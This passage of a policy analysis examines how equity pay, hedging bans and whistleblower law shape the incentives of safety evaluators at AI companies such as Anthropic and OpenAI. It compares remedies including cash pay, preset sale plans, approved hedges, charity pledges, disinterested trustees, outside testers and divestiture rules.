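No court or regulator is known to have ruled on whether a hedging ban can impede a report, so any answer has to be inferred from the wording of the laws and from similar cases. The nearest cases concern agreements that let staff report but make them give up any whistleblower award, which removes a financial reason to report. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 for using such terms in separation agreements. A hedging ban also gives employees a financial reason not to report, because it leaves them exposed to the fall in price that their report may cause.

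But the comparison is weak. An award waiver applies only to people who report, while a hedging ban applies to everyone and has other purposes, such as preventing insider trading. The SEC makes a ban on short sales a condition of its exemption for private companies with many option holders, so it would be odd for the agency to treat the same kind of restriction as an unlawful obstacle. Even the broader wording that Gitau and colleagues propose covers only agreements that someone could reasonably read as restricting reporting, and few people would read a hedging ban that way.

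An employee would have a better case if her company enforced the ban selectively. Suppose ten employees have made forward contracts without permission and the company knows about all of them. It ignores nine and cancels the shares of the tenth, who reported a safety problem to the state attorney general a month earlier. She could argue that the company was punishing her for the report.

Under section 1102.5 and SB 53, she would first have to show that her report contributed to the decision to cancel her shares. The company would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have cancelled them anyway, which would be hard to prove because the nine colleagues kept theirs. California law also presumes retaliation when an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a report covered by section 1102.5, though the employer can rebut this. If the company had cancelled the shares of all ten,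 she would probably lose.

This risk is greatest for a company that has been lax about enforcing its rules. If it overlooked unauthorised deals in its shares for years and then acted against a critic, it would have to explain why she was the first person it acted against.

### Hedging first and reporting afterwards

If an employee learns of a danger at work and hedges her equity before the public knows about it, the trade may be insider trading, and whistleblower law does not excuse it even if she reports the danger the next day. The same could be true of a private contract over OpenAI shares if she hid the danger from the buyer.

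The trade could weaken her protection too. She might prove that her report contributed to her dismissal and still lose if the company showed that it dismisses anyone who breaks its hedging rules. Employers and employees often dispute the reasons for a dismissal even without such a trade. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company said her objections played no part in the dismissal and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. An unauthorised hedge would give an employer a reason that is much easier to document.

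She could avoid insider trading on that information by waiting until the danger is public, but the share price would probably have fallen by then. She could also avoid it by hedging before she knew of any danger, as Alex Turner wanted to do, but a hedging ban prevents that.

### How an award differs from a hedge

An award could more than make up for the fall in the value of an employee's shares. If her report led the SEC to collect $20 million from her employer, she would receive between $2 million and $6 million. The hedge on her 10,000 vested shares would pay $166,000 after a 20% fall. Even a $2 million award would be worth more on average than the hedge's payout if she had more than an 8.3% chance of receiving it, though she might wait years for the money.

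But the two pay out in different circumstances.

| What happens | SEC award | Hedge |
|---|---|---|
| Her report exposes fraud and the price falls | Pays if the SEC collects a large enough penalty | Pays |
| Her report exposes fraud and the price does not fall | Pays on the same condition | Pays nothing |
| She exposes a danger that breaks no securities law, and the price falls | Pays nothing | Pays |
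| She raises a false alarm and the price falls | Pays nothing | Pays |
| The price falls for some unrelated reason | Pays nothing | Pays |

A whistleblower award gives an employee a reason to gather good evidence, because she is paid only if the SEC acts on it. A hedge pays without anyone checking whether she was right, but if it only offsets the loss on her shares, she gains nothing from a false alarm. An award can leave her much richer, which may encourage her to take a problem to the SEC when she could have had it fixed inside the company.

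Under British law, an employee who goes to the press loses whistleblower protection if she does so for personal gain, though rewards payable under legislation do not count. Profit from a hedge that paid out more than she lost on her equity would probably count as personal gain. It is less clear whether a payout that only offset her loss would.

No whistleblower award is available for reporting most AI dangers. The federal bill would not create one, as Legal 500 notes, and neither does SB 53. An employee could receive an award under the False Claims Act if she showed that an AI company had defrauded the government, for instance by lying about the safety of a model it sold to the military. She would receive nothing under that law for reporting that a company had openly released a dangerous model.

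Awards also do nothing about motivated reasoning, because an evaluator who has persuaded herself that a model is safe has nothing to report.

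## Ways to remove the conflict without letting staff bet against their employer

A company that bans hedging can still weaken the conflict by changing how it pays safety staff, when those staff sell their shares, or who decides whether to release a model. The table applies four tests to each remedy.

| Remedy | Removes price risk? | Removes forfeiture risk? | New way to trade on inside information? | Who pays? |
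|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cash instead of equity | Yes, on new pay | Yes, unless the cash vests over time | No | The company |
| Grants fixed in dollars | Yes, until they vest | No | No, if the dates are fixed | Shareholders |
| Automatic sale at vesting | Yes, once shares vest | No | No | The employee, who misses later gains |
| Preset trading plan | Gradually, with each sale | No | Very little | The employee, who bears losses while she waits |
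| Approved hedge on vested shares | Yes, on those shares | No | Very little, if it is automatic | The employee or the company |
| Outside fund that buys staff equity | Yes, on the shares it agrees to buy | No | Yes, if staff choose when to sell | The employee or donors |
| Donation pledge | Only for the donor's own wealth | No | No | The employee and shareholders |
| Interview question | No | No | No | Almost nobody |
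| Deciders with no stake | For them, not for staff | For them, not for staff | No, if they may not trade | The company or outside funders |
| Compulsory divestiture | Yes, on shares she can sell | No | Very little, if the dates are fixed | The employee; the government if it defers tax |

No AI company is publicly known to pay its safety staff in cash instead of equity, or to have exempted them from a hedging ban. Anthropic uses several of the other remedies, though mostly for reasons other than protecting its evaluators' judgement.

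### Cash pay

Scholl's proposal to pay risk evaluators in cash is the simplest remedy. An evaluator without equity loses nothing when the share price falls and has no shares to forfeit, although she can still lose her job.

Companies use vesting partly to keep people from leaving, and they might want to vest cash for the same reason. Suppose an employer replaces a $600,000 share grant with a $600,000 cash bonus that vests evenly over four years. If it dismisses an evaluator after one year, she loses the unvested $450,000. A fall in the share price no longer affects her bonus, but she could still lose a large part of it by being dismissed, so a company that wants her to speak freely should pay the money as ordinary salary.

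One reader of Scholl's proposal objected that AI companies pay in equity because they lack cash. Another estimated that replacing the equity of 1,000 mid-level engineers and researchers would cost about $600 million a year. The replies were that a large company can sell shares to investors and pay staff with the proceeds, and that only a small fraction of employees evaluate risks.

At $600,000 each, replacing the equity of 50 evaluators would cost $30 million a year. Anthropic held $112.4 billion in cash at the end of June 2026, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*, so a year's cost would be less than 0.03% of its cash. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, so that cash is not all spare, but $30 million is negligible next to those commitments too. The cost objection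 is much stronger for a small start-up.

Selling shares to raise the money also costs existing shareholders about as much as granting the shares to staff. At $83 a share, Anthropic would have to sell about 361,000 shares to raise $30 million. Outside investors, rather than the evaluators, would then bear the price risk.

The harder problem is that many evaluators would not want cash instead of shares, because even a fair offer can look bad to employees who expect the company to grow. Someone who took $600,000 in cash instead of shares at Anthropic's April 2026 tender price of $25.91 would have given up shares worth about $1.9 million by the November listing.

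Carlsmith, who joined Anthropic to work on Claude's character, distinguished between paying safety staff the same amount in cash and informally expecting them to refuse their equity and get nothing in return. He noted that paying them substantially less would make their jobs less attractive than work on making models more capable, especially to researchers who care about both safety and money. Candidates may also be unable to swap equity for cash on their own. Axios reports that Anthropic does not negotiate pay, so a candidate who asked for cash might have to choose between the standard offer and giving up the equity without compensation.

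A commenter pointed out that a separate pay scale would also make it harder to move into or out of evaluation work. An engineer who transferred to the evaluation team after three years would keep the shares she already had, and paying her in cash from then on would not remove the risk of holding them.

A commenter on *Pay risk evaluators in cash not equity* thought that if every evaluator were incorruptible and entirely altruistic, normal equity pay would be justified, because a warning is more credible from someone who stands to lose money by giving it. Given the actual situation at AI companies, the commenter preferred cash. Cash pay also gives evaluators an answer to the common suspicion that companies talk about catastrophic risks because it is good for business, since an evaluator who owns no shares does not profit from the publicity.

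### Grants fixed in dollars and sale at vesting

A company that wants to keep paying in shares can fix the value of the grant instead of the number of shares. Suppose it promises an evaluator $200,000 of stock, to be delivered on a set date and converted into shares at that day's price. She receives about 2,410 shares if the price is $83 and about 3,012 if it is $66.40. Either way the shares are worth $200,000, so a fall in the price before that date costs her nothing.

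The date of the conversion is essential. Companies often describe a grant in dollars but convert it into shares at the start, which leaves the employee with the full price risk until the shares vest. If the company converts the grant at vesting instead, existing shareholders bear that risk, because the company has to issue more shares if the price has fallen.

If she plans to keep the shares, late conversion could give her a reason to bring forward bad news, because she would want the price to be low on the conversion date and high afterwards. The company can reduce this incentive by converting at the average price over several months, or remove it by selling the shares as soon as they vest.

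Automatic sale at vesting also works with ordinary grants. The employee stops bearing price risk on each batch of shares the day she receives it, and if she cannot choose the date, she cannot use inside information to time the sale. For RSUs, this usually adds little tax, because the US government taxes them as income at vesting whether or not she sells. Her unvested shares still carry price risk unless the company has also fixed their value. Doing both removes almost all her price risk without a hedge, though she can still forfeit unvested shares.

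Both remedies require a buyer. In 2025, while Anthropic was still private, it let current and former staff with at least two years' service sell up to 20% of their shares back to the company, with a limit of $2 million each (The Decoder, *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*). Someone with $5 million of shares could sell only $1 million, and the dollar limit mattered only to people with more than $10 million. Every seller therefore had to keep at least 80% of their shares, however worried they were about the conflict.

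### What preset trading plans achieve

Most Anthropic staff will soon have to sell shares through preset plans. During an ordinary trading window, an employee can decide how much to sell and when. A preset plan removes most of that discretion because she fixes each sale in advance, but it can allow sales outside the windows, as Mint's *Anthropic may require all employees to follow preset stock sale plans* explains.

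This makes the plans a good safeguard against insider trading, but they reduce price risk slowly because the unsold shares stay exposed. A Google employee who found that a model was dangerous could not legally sell on that knowledge either, but she could have sold all her vested shares in an earlier window, before she learned of the danger. To get the same protection, the employee with the plan would have had to schedule larger sales from the start.

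A minimum price in the plan can slow her sales further. If she sets it at $90 and the shares trade at $83, the plan sells nothing. The minimum protects her from selling at a low price, but it leaves her holding more shares just when bad news has arrived.

A plan could create a new conflict, because an employee who cannot move a scheduled sale may still be able to delay reporting bad news until after it. If her plan sells 3,000 shares on 1 March and she finds a fault on 25 February, waiting a week to report it could save her $49,800 if the news would lower the price by 20%. Rule 10b5-1 requires her to act in good faith with respect to the plan, but she could easily explain a week's delay as extra checking. Frequent small sales would weaken the temptation. If the plan sold 50 shares each day, delaying the report by a day would save her only $830.

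Anthropic's plans may help safety less directly, because they should also let executives speak more openly with staff. A company that worries less about insider trading has less reason to keep news of a failed safety test within a small group, so more people could notice if managers played the failure down.

### A hedge that the company approves

A company could permit one kind of hedge and forbid all others. On a fixed date each quarter, a bank chosen by the company would hedge all the vested shares that participants could not yet sell. Employees would sign up when they joined the company, before they knew anything about unreleased models, and could leave the scheme only after giving long notice. Whenever a participant sold shares, the company would reduce her hedge by the same number. Participants could therefore never gain from a fall in the price or choose when to hedge.

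The contract would need to be a forward or something close to it. A put with a strike of $83 would protect her from losses below $83, but it would not remove the conflict at higher prices. If the shares rose to $120 and a warning took them back to $100, she would lose $20 a share and the put would pay nothing. The contract would also have to end without payment if the company cancelled her shares, because an ordinary forward could leave her in debt.

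Habryka guessed that people would pay 5% for Turner's custom hedge. At that rate, hedging $830,000 of shares would cost $41,500, and a company could do this for 50 evaluators for about $2.1 million. It might want to pay, since it would benefit from being able to show that the evaluators' advice was independent.

Such a scheme would help staff much more at some companies than at others. Google staff can sell vested shares in ordinary trading windows, so a hedge on those shares would add little. It would help most at OpenAI, where employees can own millions of dollars of shares but have to wait for a tender offer to sell them. OpenAI's terms already let it consent to a transfer in writing, so it could approve a scheme without rewriting them. At Anthropic, a scheme would have to exclude shares already in preset trading plans, because hedging those would remove the plan's legal defence. The banks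 underwriting the listing might also have to agree to the scheme during the lock-up.

An outside fund could take the same risk from employees at several companies. It would agree in advance to buy each researcher's shares as they vested, as in the contract Habryka suggested, and would then own the shares or their proceeds. A fund with equal amounts of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic equity would lose about 17% if one company's shares halved after a safety scandal, whereas a researcher at that company who had kept her shares might lose half her savings. An event that frightened investors in all three companies would cost the fund much more.

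The fund's main problem would be that employees know more than it does. If they could choose each quarter whether to sell, those who had seen a failed test would sell and the others would keep their shares. The fund would lose money and have to lower its prices until only people with bad news wanted to sell. It could avoid this by signing up researchers before they started work and buying every batch of their shares on the agreed terms.

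Donors who care about AI safety might accept a loss to make the fund cheap for researchers. They would then own a large stake in AI companies, and a charity that held it would have its own reason to hope that nobody raised an alarm. The companies could also refuse the transfers. No such fund is publicly known to exist.

### Giving the shares to charity

An employee who gives her shares away no longer gains personally when they rise. Anthropic encourages such gifts by adding three of its own shares for each one that longer-serving staff pledge to charity, and one for each that newer staff pledge. About half of its employees take part, according to The New Indian Express' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund*.

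Anthropic has reserved more than 550 million shares to match charitable pledges made before 30 September 2026, according to UA.News' *Anthropic IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, which relays reporting by TechCrunch. TechCrunch estimated that employees had pledged about $23 billion and that the company might add about $53 billion, depending on the share price when the shares change hands. Shareholders bear the cost of the match, although Anthropic's adjusted profit leaves it out. Gulf News reports that the company had a third-quarter operating loss of $567 million and an adjusted profit of $2.46 billion, which excludes stock pay and non-cash charitable contributions.

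A pledge does not remove the conflict for someone who cares about the charity. Suppose an employee with 10,000 vested shares pledges 5,000 of them and Anthropic adds 15,000. If the share price then falls by $16.60 before the charity can sell, she loses $83,000 on the shares she kept and the charity loses $332,000. Without the pledge, she would have lost $166,000 and the charity nothing.

Whether the pledge weakens her wish for a high share price depends on how much she values a dollar for the charity compared with a dollar of her own:

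| Value she puts on a charity dollar | Felt loss without the pledge | Felt loss with the pledge |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | $166,000 | $116,200 |
| 25 cents | $166,000 | $166,000 |
| 50 cents | $166,000 | $249,000 |

When every dollar an employee gives up brings the charity four, the pledge weakens her reason to want the shares to rise only if she values a dollar for the charity at less than 25 cents of her own money. The pledge becomes worth making for the charity's sake at that same value. With a one-for-one match, both thresholds rise to 50 cents. An employee who pledges because she cares about the cause therefore has at least as strong a reason as before to want the shares to rise. The pledge weakens the conflict only for people who make it largely for other reasons, such as tax relief or the good opinion of their colleagues.

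The Anthropic employee who had promised half his equity to charity accepted that the pledged money was still a source of bias, though he thought his own shares added little to it. He had also considered irrevocably committing all his equity to donations, or never taking possession of it. He thought this would mainly help by showing outsiders that he did not have this particular bias, rather than by making him think more clearly.

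A donor who supports AI safety work can also persuade herself that keeping quiet is the responsible choice. TechCrunch's interviews suggested that much of the money would go to AI safety research and to organisations associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible. If a warning would lower the value of her planned gift to safety research by $332,000, she has to weigh the warning against the research the money would fund. The charities expecting the money face the same conflict, and some of them might otherwise be Anthropic's best-informed critics.

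Anthropic's own charitable fund creates a stronger version of this incentive. The fund received 5% of the company's shares, nearly 850 million, and UA.News reports that its stake may grow by two percentage points each time Anthropic's valuation passes certain levels. The next level corresponds to a share price of about $124.50. Two percentage points would be about 340 million shares, worth roughly $42 billion at that price. If the shares were at $123, an employee who cared about the fund's work might think that even slightly bad news could cost it tens of billions of dollars.

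Pledging shares does not weaken this reason to want a high price until a charity has received and sold them. Many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. The employee with the half pledge believed that many colleagues who intended to donate had increased their exposure, using money from earlier share sales to exercise more options, because this could greatly increase what they could eventually give.

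Donating equity does not reduce the risk of forfeiture and may add to it. If a company dismisses an employee who has pledged 5,000 unvested shares with a three-for-one match, the charity presumably loses both those shares and the 15,000 matching shares.

OpenAI's staff have had much less control over when they can give. *OpenAI is finally letting employees donate their equity to charity* (Field, 2025) reports that the company held donation rounds in 2021 and 2022 and then none for about three years. In a 2024 tender offer, staff sold about $1.5 billion of shares to the investment company SoftBank. OpenAI then told them to expect a donation round soon, but later put it on hold indefinitely.

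OpenAI announced a new donation round in November 2025 for current and former employees with eligible shares. They had less time to decide than the 20 business days US rules require for a tender offer, although OpenAI strongly recommended that they consult a tax or financial adviser first. Field's source said some people found it hard to take part at such short notice and others had fewer units left to give. The share price had risen from about $430 in the October tender to about $483, so anyone who gave up waiting and sold in October missed a 12% gain for their charity.

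A former OpenAI employee who wanted to remove her conflict by giving her shares away would therefore have had to wait for the company she might criticise to hold a donation round. OpenAI is not known to have excluded critics from these rounds, but she could not have been sure beforehand that it would include her.

### Asking candidates about a worthless stock

A company could also try to hire people who aren't influenced by the share price. Every candidate at Anthropic goes through a culture interview, which includes a question about the company giving up its AI ambitions for safety and its stock becoming worthless as a result.

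Some candidates remember being asked about a stock crash, others a more general question about safety and revenue. A former employee told Axios that interviewers receive suggested questions instead of a full script, which may explain the difference. Two former employees said the question had not previously been part of the interview process, while posts on the workplace site Blind suggest that candidates were hearing it in 2025. One person familiar with the matter said Dario Amodei had questioned whether newer employees were joining for the right reasons.

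A candidate's answer is weak evidence because the approved one is easy to guess. Suppose 60% of candidates would support such a decision and all of them say so, as do half of the others. A candidate who gives the approved answer then has a 75% chance of meaning it. If coaching raises the share of the others who give it from half to 90%, that chance falls to 62.5%, barely above the 60% before the interview. Axios, citing Bloomberg, notes that some candidates for jobs at leading AI companies pay thousands of dollars for coaching or practice interviews.

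Interviewers may also hold an honest answer to this question against a candidate. The candidate who recalled admitting they would not be happy thought the interviewer "didn't seem to like that answer". But someone can be unhappy about losing a fortune and still report a dangerous model, and evaluators need to be candid because their job is largely to tell managers things they don't want to hear.

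Even a sincere answer describes how a candidate feels before she owns any shares. A few years later she may have $1.66 million in shares, a mortgage and a charity counting on her. The question could still help by deterring people who care only about money and giving employees something to remind each other of when they face a costly decision.

### Trustees and evaluators with no shares

If a company cannot remove its employees' stake, it can give the decision to someone who has none. US companies commonly give directors stock to align their interests with those of shareholders. Anthropic tried to balance this with its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small body that helps choose the company's directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the original plan for five "financially disinterested" members who would, over time, gain the power to choose a majority of the board. The trustees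 hold no equity and do not share in profits, and Anthropic pays them only for their time and service.

Under the structure Anthropic set out for its listing, the trustees can generally elect and remove a majority of the board. They do this through a class of stock that has no economic rights, so they don't gain or lose money when the company's value changes, and they have no equity to forfeit.

However, the trustees do not decide whether to release a model. They choose directors, who are not bound by the trustees' requirement to be financially disinterested. Mowshowitz calls the Trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The directors also depend on information from staff. If evaluators with shares repeated a failed test until the model passed, even a board with no financial interest would see only the passing result.

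People with large stakes may also be able to overrule the trustees. Before the listing, a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could end the arrangement, according to Fortune (2026). *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that such a body must oppose stakeholders with enormous incentives, and that its founding documents could easily leave it without real power even if nobody intended this.

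The listing gave the co-founders 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can now overrule the Trust. The people with the most Anthropic equity could therefore override the disinterested trustees. The founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, but the argument about donors applies to an altruistic founder on a far larger scale.

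Outside evaluators examine the models themselves, so they can correct a problem that the trustees cannot. A tester from an organisation such as METR can read the same results as a company's own evaluator without owning shares in the company. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic intends to accept embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company, but will slow development only as part of an industry-wide effort.

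Outside testers' independence has limits too. A company decides what they may see, and if it also pays them, they may worry about losing the contract. They could own shares in AI companies or hope to work for one. They also need help from insiders, and Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR when the company dismissed him. Cash pay or a hedge for a few inside evaluators would work better alongside outside testing than instead of it, because the outside testers could check whether the insiders had interpreted the evidence fairly.

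### The rule for US government officials

US federal law makes officials give up either a financial stake or the decisions that would affect it. Section 208 of Title 18 of the US Code, a criminal law, forbids executive branch officials to take part personally and substantially in a particular matter that would directly and predictably affect their own financial interests. It also counts the interests of a spouse or minor child, so it would cover the kind of household conflict that Scholl raised about a policy adviser.

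Suppose a federal official owns $200,000 of Anthropic shares and her agency is deciding whether to buy Claude. She can stay out of the decision, ask for a waiver, or sell her shares. In a matter that involves specific companies, holdings of up to $15,000 in listed shares are exempt, which is about 180 Anthropic shares at $83. The hypothetical evaluator with 10,000 vested shares has more than 50 times as many.

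Selling can mean a large tax bill, which would discourage people from taking government jobs. An official who has to sell can therefore first apply to the Office of Government Ethics for a certificate of divestiture. The certificate lets her postpone the tax on her gain if she puts the proceeds into US government bonds or diversified funds within 60 days. If her shares cost $30,000 and she sells them for $830,000, a 20% tax on the gain would be $160,000, which she would pay only when she sells the replacement investments.

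An AI company could adopt a similar rule without new legislation. It would list the jobs that involve deciding or advising on whether a model is safe to release. Anyone who took one of these jobs would have to sell their vested shares on a fixed schedule, and the company would replace their unvested shares with cash of equal value. The evaluator in the earlier example would receive $830,000 for her vested shares and a promise of another $830,000 in cash. She would have no price risk left after the sales. If the company also promised to pay the cash even if it dismissed her for raising a concern, she would have much less to lose by raising one.

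Private-sector employees cannot get certificates of divestiture, so an employee who sold her shares would owe the tax at once unless Congress extended the scheme to them. This would matter most to early employees with very cheap options. An unlisted company would also have to buy the shares itself or find a buyer, and a newly listed company would need to make an exception to its lock-up.

Unlike a federal official, an evaluator at an AI company draws her salary from the company whose product she is judging, even after she has sold every share. Government agencies can also usually hand a decision to another official who has no financial interest in it. If Anthropic or OpenAI told every employee with equity to stay out of release decisions, hardly anyone who understood the models would be left to make them.
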